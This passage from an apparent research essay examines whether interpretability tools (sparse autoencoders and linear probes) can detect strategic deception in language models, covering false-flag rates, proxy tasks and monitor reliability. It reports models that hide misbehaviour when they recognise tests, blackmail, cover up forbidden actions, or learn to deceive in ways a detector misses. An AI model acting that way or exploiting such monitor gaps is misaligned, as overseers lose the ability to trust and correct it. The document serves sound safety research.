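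Acting on a result can change the system it describes, which complicates the last step. Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Villagers were better off at first, but then landowners found that rented harvesting machines suited the tighter schedule better than hired workers, and the poorer villagers lost wages. Deception detectors could have a similar problem. Smith and colleagues mention that developers could use a detector during training to make a model deceive less. The model might instead learn to deceive in ways the detector misses, so developers would have to repeat the tests on the retrained model.

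### Applying the steps to two claims

The table applies the steps to one claim about a failure and one about a success.

| Step | Absorption will leave gaps in a deception latent | A probe trained on instructed lies will catch strategic deception |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Passes if it names the SAE design | Passes if it gives a recall and a false-positive rate |
| Stages | Passes: the last stage is the latent's value | Passes: the last stage is the probe's score |
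| Critical differences | Untested: the model may have no general deception feature | Untested: nothing in the prompt asks for strategic deception |
| Checks without target labels | Passes for the SAE, untested for the model | Fails: the score also depends on obedience |
| Intermediate concepts | Passes on word meanings, untested on kinds of lie | Passes on some kinds of lie, fails on others |
| Prediction and baseline | Untested | Fails to beat a model that reads the transcript |
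| Action | Don't rely on a single latent | Use the score to choose replies for review |

There is good initial reason to expect absorption to transfer, because the tool causes it. The uncertain stage is the model's representation, since nobody has shown that models have a general deception feature and narrower features that always imply it.

Researchers could look for such pairs without labels by comparing the latents' directions. This is better than counting how often latents fire together, which would miss the pairs that matter because a latent that has completely absorbed the general feature never fires alongside the general latent. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 activations per token, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, in magnitude, so the "short" latent's similarity of 0.12 to the S probe was well above chance. A search for latents unexpectedly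 similar to a suspected deception direction would produce candidates, though it would also pick up latents for related topics.

The next test could use lies that already have labels, such as DolusChat's fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. If absorption occurs, a general deception latent will miss one kind almost entirely, and another latent will carry the missing part of the deception direction. A linear probe trained on the same examples is the baseline, and it should catch the lies the latent misses. If the probe misses them too, the problem may be the labels or the model.

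Weak evidence of the gaps is enough to justify adding a probe or more latents when a developer watches only one deception latent, because adding them takes little effort. The evidence doesn't justify abandoning SAEs altogether. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on Google DeepMind's change of approach, still recommends them for suggesting unexpected hypotheses.

There is more evidence on the claim about probes, and much of it is unfavourable. An instructed lie starts with a request to be dishonest, whereas strategic deception starts with the model's own goal and a belief about its audience, and may involve no false statement. The probe could still transfer if both led to a common internal state, such as an intention to mislead, and the probe detected that state, but it would fail to transfer if it detected the request.

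Researchers can test this without any examples of strategic deception by using cases where telling the truth conflicts with following instructions. Apollo's main probe failed when von Klinski and colleagues ran such a test. Its score changed with something other than deception, and an agent that merely ignores an instruction could trigger it. This is a problem even if, as a defender could argue, the probe had no deception to detect because none of the answers was an attempt to deceive.

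In the intermediate tests, the probe scored high on insider trading and prompted sandbagging but failed on concealed gender. The evidence supports only a narrower claim about blatant deception, and even there the probe added little to what GPT-4o could detect from the transcripts.

Smith and colleagues acknowledge that training on simple cases and hoping it generalises to harder ones has worked in many areas of machine learning. This is a fair reason to keep trying the approach, but not a reason to trust a particular detector without testing it.

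### What a flag is worth

Suppose the claim about probes is true, and the detector catches 95 per cent of strategically deceptive responses with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. Suppose also that one response in 10,000 is deceptive. The table shows the expected results for a million responses.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
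| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

The chance that a flagged response is deceptive is 95/10,094, or 0.94 per cent. About 1 flag in 106 is correct.

That is still much better than reading responses at random, where only 1 in 10,000 would be deceptive. By reading only the flagged responses, about 1 per cent of the total, a team would find 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. The detector is therefore good enough to choose which responses to review, but a team that halted a deployment at each flag would be wrong 105 times out of 106.

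The difference lies in the cost of each action. Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, argues that calls for concrete tasks won't settle what works until researchers define formally what a concrete task is. In its simplest form, decision theory recommends an action when

p × B > C

where p is the chance that the flag is correct, B is the harm the action prevents if it is, and C is the cost of the action. If a review costs $5, then at p = 1/106 it is worthwhile when catching a deceptive response prevents more than $530 of harm. If halting the deployment costs $10 million, a single flag justifies it only when the harm exceeds about $1.06 billion. Some people would put the harm from a scheming model that high. Even they should usually review the response first, because a $5 check could avoid most of the unnecessary halts.

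A second detector can remove most of the false flags if its errors are unrelated to the first's. With the same error rates, it would flag about 90 of the 95 deceptive responses again but only about 100 of the 9,999 honest ones, so nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct. But two probes trained on the same instructed lies might wrongly flag the same honest responses, in which case the second would add almost nothing. Without a second detector, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the flags to be correct.

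The same detector looks much better in a test where deception is common. If 100 of 1,000 responses are deceptive, it flags 95 of the deceptive responses and 9 honest ones, so 91 per cent of its flags are correct. That figure would be lower if the honest responses in the test tended to score high, as they did in Apollo's scenarios.

Halting a deployment is a decision about a whole model, so a developer might look at the total number of flags. If deception became ten times as common, flags per million responses would rise from 10,094 to 10,940. Chance variation is only about 100, so the rise would be easy to see. But an increase in the false-positive rate from 1 to 1.08 per cent would produce about the same total, and a change in the topics users ask about could easily cause such an increase. The developer would therefore have good reason to investigate the rise before concluding that the model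 had become more deceptive.

Using the detector to clear a model of deception is even riskier, because it depends on recall. With a recall of 95 per cent, only about 1 in 198,000 unflagged responses is deceptive. If the true recall on strategic deception were 20 per cent, about 1 in 12,400 would be, which is hardly better than the original 1 in 10,000. The flag rate would be almost the same in both cases, so the developer could not tell from it that the absence of a flag was such weak evidence of honesty.

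### Which stand-in tasks to choose

The procedure depends on intermediate tasks, and researchers disagree about which ones to choose. Google DeepMind recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety, which it calls a North Star, and then choosing a *proxy task* that can be measured on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would make researchers more confident that they had made progress towards the goal.

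Its main example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to zero, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic computed the difference in activations between a prompt about being tested and a prompt about real use, then subtracted it while the model ran. This raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8 per cent. SAEs did no better than this simple method.

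This is a useful result on a current model and a reasonable guide to what might work on later ones. Google DeepMind points out a possible confounder, which it thinks is unlikely. The direction itself might contain something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it caused the misconduct instead of revealing it. One way to check would be to steer along other directions that have similar effects on the model's general behaviour.

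First-letter spelling does badly by the proxy-task criterion, because we would learn very little about deception from a perfect score. But that criterion measures only the value of success. The spelling test was valuable because tools failed it, and the failure came from how researchers train SAEs. A task can therefore be good for rejecting tools even if it is poor for approving them. Google DeepMind leaves some room for this, since it accepts work on toy models, very small language models and artificially trained ones if the researchers make a convincing case for its relevance.

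Optimising for any proxy task can also defeat the task's purpose, for instance by favouring a lie detector that catches only written admissions. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the pragmatic approach, supports the approach but describes this kind of drift as a risk throughout. Lindsey's team uses objective tasks mainly as a final check, for a related reason. Several directions stopped Sonnet from mentioning that it was being tested but didn't make it blackmail more, so the team would have learned less by simply minimising those remarks.

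For deception, the best available proxy may not be good enough. Google DeepMind suggests testing detectors on natural cases, such as when an AI is asked whether it faked a test result. But it says it would also be reasonable to put off work on lie detection until better examples exist. The drawback of waiting is that developers will deploy models in the meantime, but it avoids years of improving detectors against the wrong target.

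A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objects to choosing research by its expected impact, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replies that most progress comes from modest improvements. They disagree mostly about how to make discoveries. A researcher who discovers something by following their curiosity still has to test it before claiming that it applies to deception, and Google DeepMind recommends looking for such a test after about two weeks of exploration.

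### How much understanding a safety claim needs

The more ambitious alternative is to understand completely how networks work. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, published a few days after the DeepMind post, defends this goal and points to progress in finding simpler circuits that faithfully reproduce what a model does. It argues, among other reasons, that understanding the mechanism helps when competing explanations are hard to distinguish by behaviour alone. Deception is a strong example, since an honest mistake and a deliberate lie can produce the same words.

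The difficulty is that the understanding may have to be nearly complete. In an earlier dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, one participant roughly estimated that an explanation would need to account for about 99 per cent of a large model's performance. In this participant's view, falling below 98 per cent would be like going from GPT-4 back to GPT-3.5, so an explanation that covered 90 per cent might leave out all the abilities that made the newer model dangerous. The other participant doubted that so much was needed in general, but agreed that ruling out deception by listing all of a model's features might take 99.9 per cent. For an attention head in GPT-2 Small, one of the best-explained components at the time, a loose description accounted for 77 per cent of its effect on predictions, and a more specific one for 30 to 40 per cent.

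These estimates concern proving that a model contains nothing dangerous. Judging a particular transfer claim takes much less effort, because researchers need to understand only the stages where a difference would overturn it. Work towards full understanding can still help identify those stages.

Boxo raises a different objection to the pragmatic approach in the post *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, arguing that researchers can build a simple probe without understanding the model but need that understanding to validate the probe. Validation brings back the problems with labels, prompted lies and trained test models. Researchers also need a range of scores from harmless models to know what counts as a high score, and those scores can shift because harmless models made in different ways may write at different lengths or in different styles. Boxo still thinks probes are reasonable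 for detecting jailbreaks, where people can judge the result from the text.

A commenter replies that some uses need neither a full mechanism nor extensive behavioural tests. For instance, a developer can have a model redo its most suspicious actions, and the commenter argues that even a somewhat informative detector will reduce the risk. The false-alarm calculation supports this up to a point, since a weak detector can still help direct attention. But the detector has to be better than chance. Some deception probes have scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies nearly nine times out of ten, and a developer who relied on those scores would mostly redo honest actions and leave deceptive ones alone. Low-stakes uses like this need less validation, but someone still has to check that higher scores indicate deception.

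The "proxy fidelity problem" described by Barez and colleagues in November 2026 concerns proxy models, not proxy tasks. An SAE stands in for part of the network that researchers want to understand. Because two networks can produce the same output by different means, the SAE may contain features or circuits that the original lacks, and may miss some that the original has. If researchers search an SAE for a deception circuit and find none, they can conclude only that they did not find one in the SAE. Absorption is one way the SAE could miss something that the model represents.

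As one remedy, Barez and colleagues discuss making matching changes in the proxy and the original. For example, researchers could replace the value of a supposed deception feature with its value from another conversation, make the equivalent change in the original model, and compare the effects on the output. Agreement over many such changes is evidence that the two work alike in that respect, but it would not show that success on a spelling task carries over to deception. Someone who tests an SAE on first letters and then uses it to look for lies is relying on both a proxy model and a proxy task, and needs evidence for each.

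Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed its main aim, which for years was to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its priorities are monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, along with basic research on how models think and generalise.

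One reason is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its thinking, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Another reason is the growing number of real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. That view is consistent with using a detector to prompt a closer look.

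In a companion post in December 2025, Google DeepMind had already proposed similar investigations of harmful actions. Such investigations could eventually supply natural cases of deception with trustworthy labels, which are what transfer claims about deception lack most. A detector would have to catch all of about 59 independent cases for researchers to be 95 per cent confident that its recall exceeds 95 per cent. Researchers would also have to establish the labels without the detector. If they decide that a model was deceiving because a tool described its activations that way, the case can't serve as evidence that the tool works.
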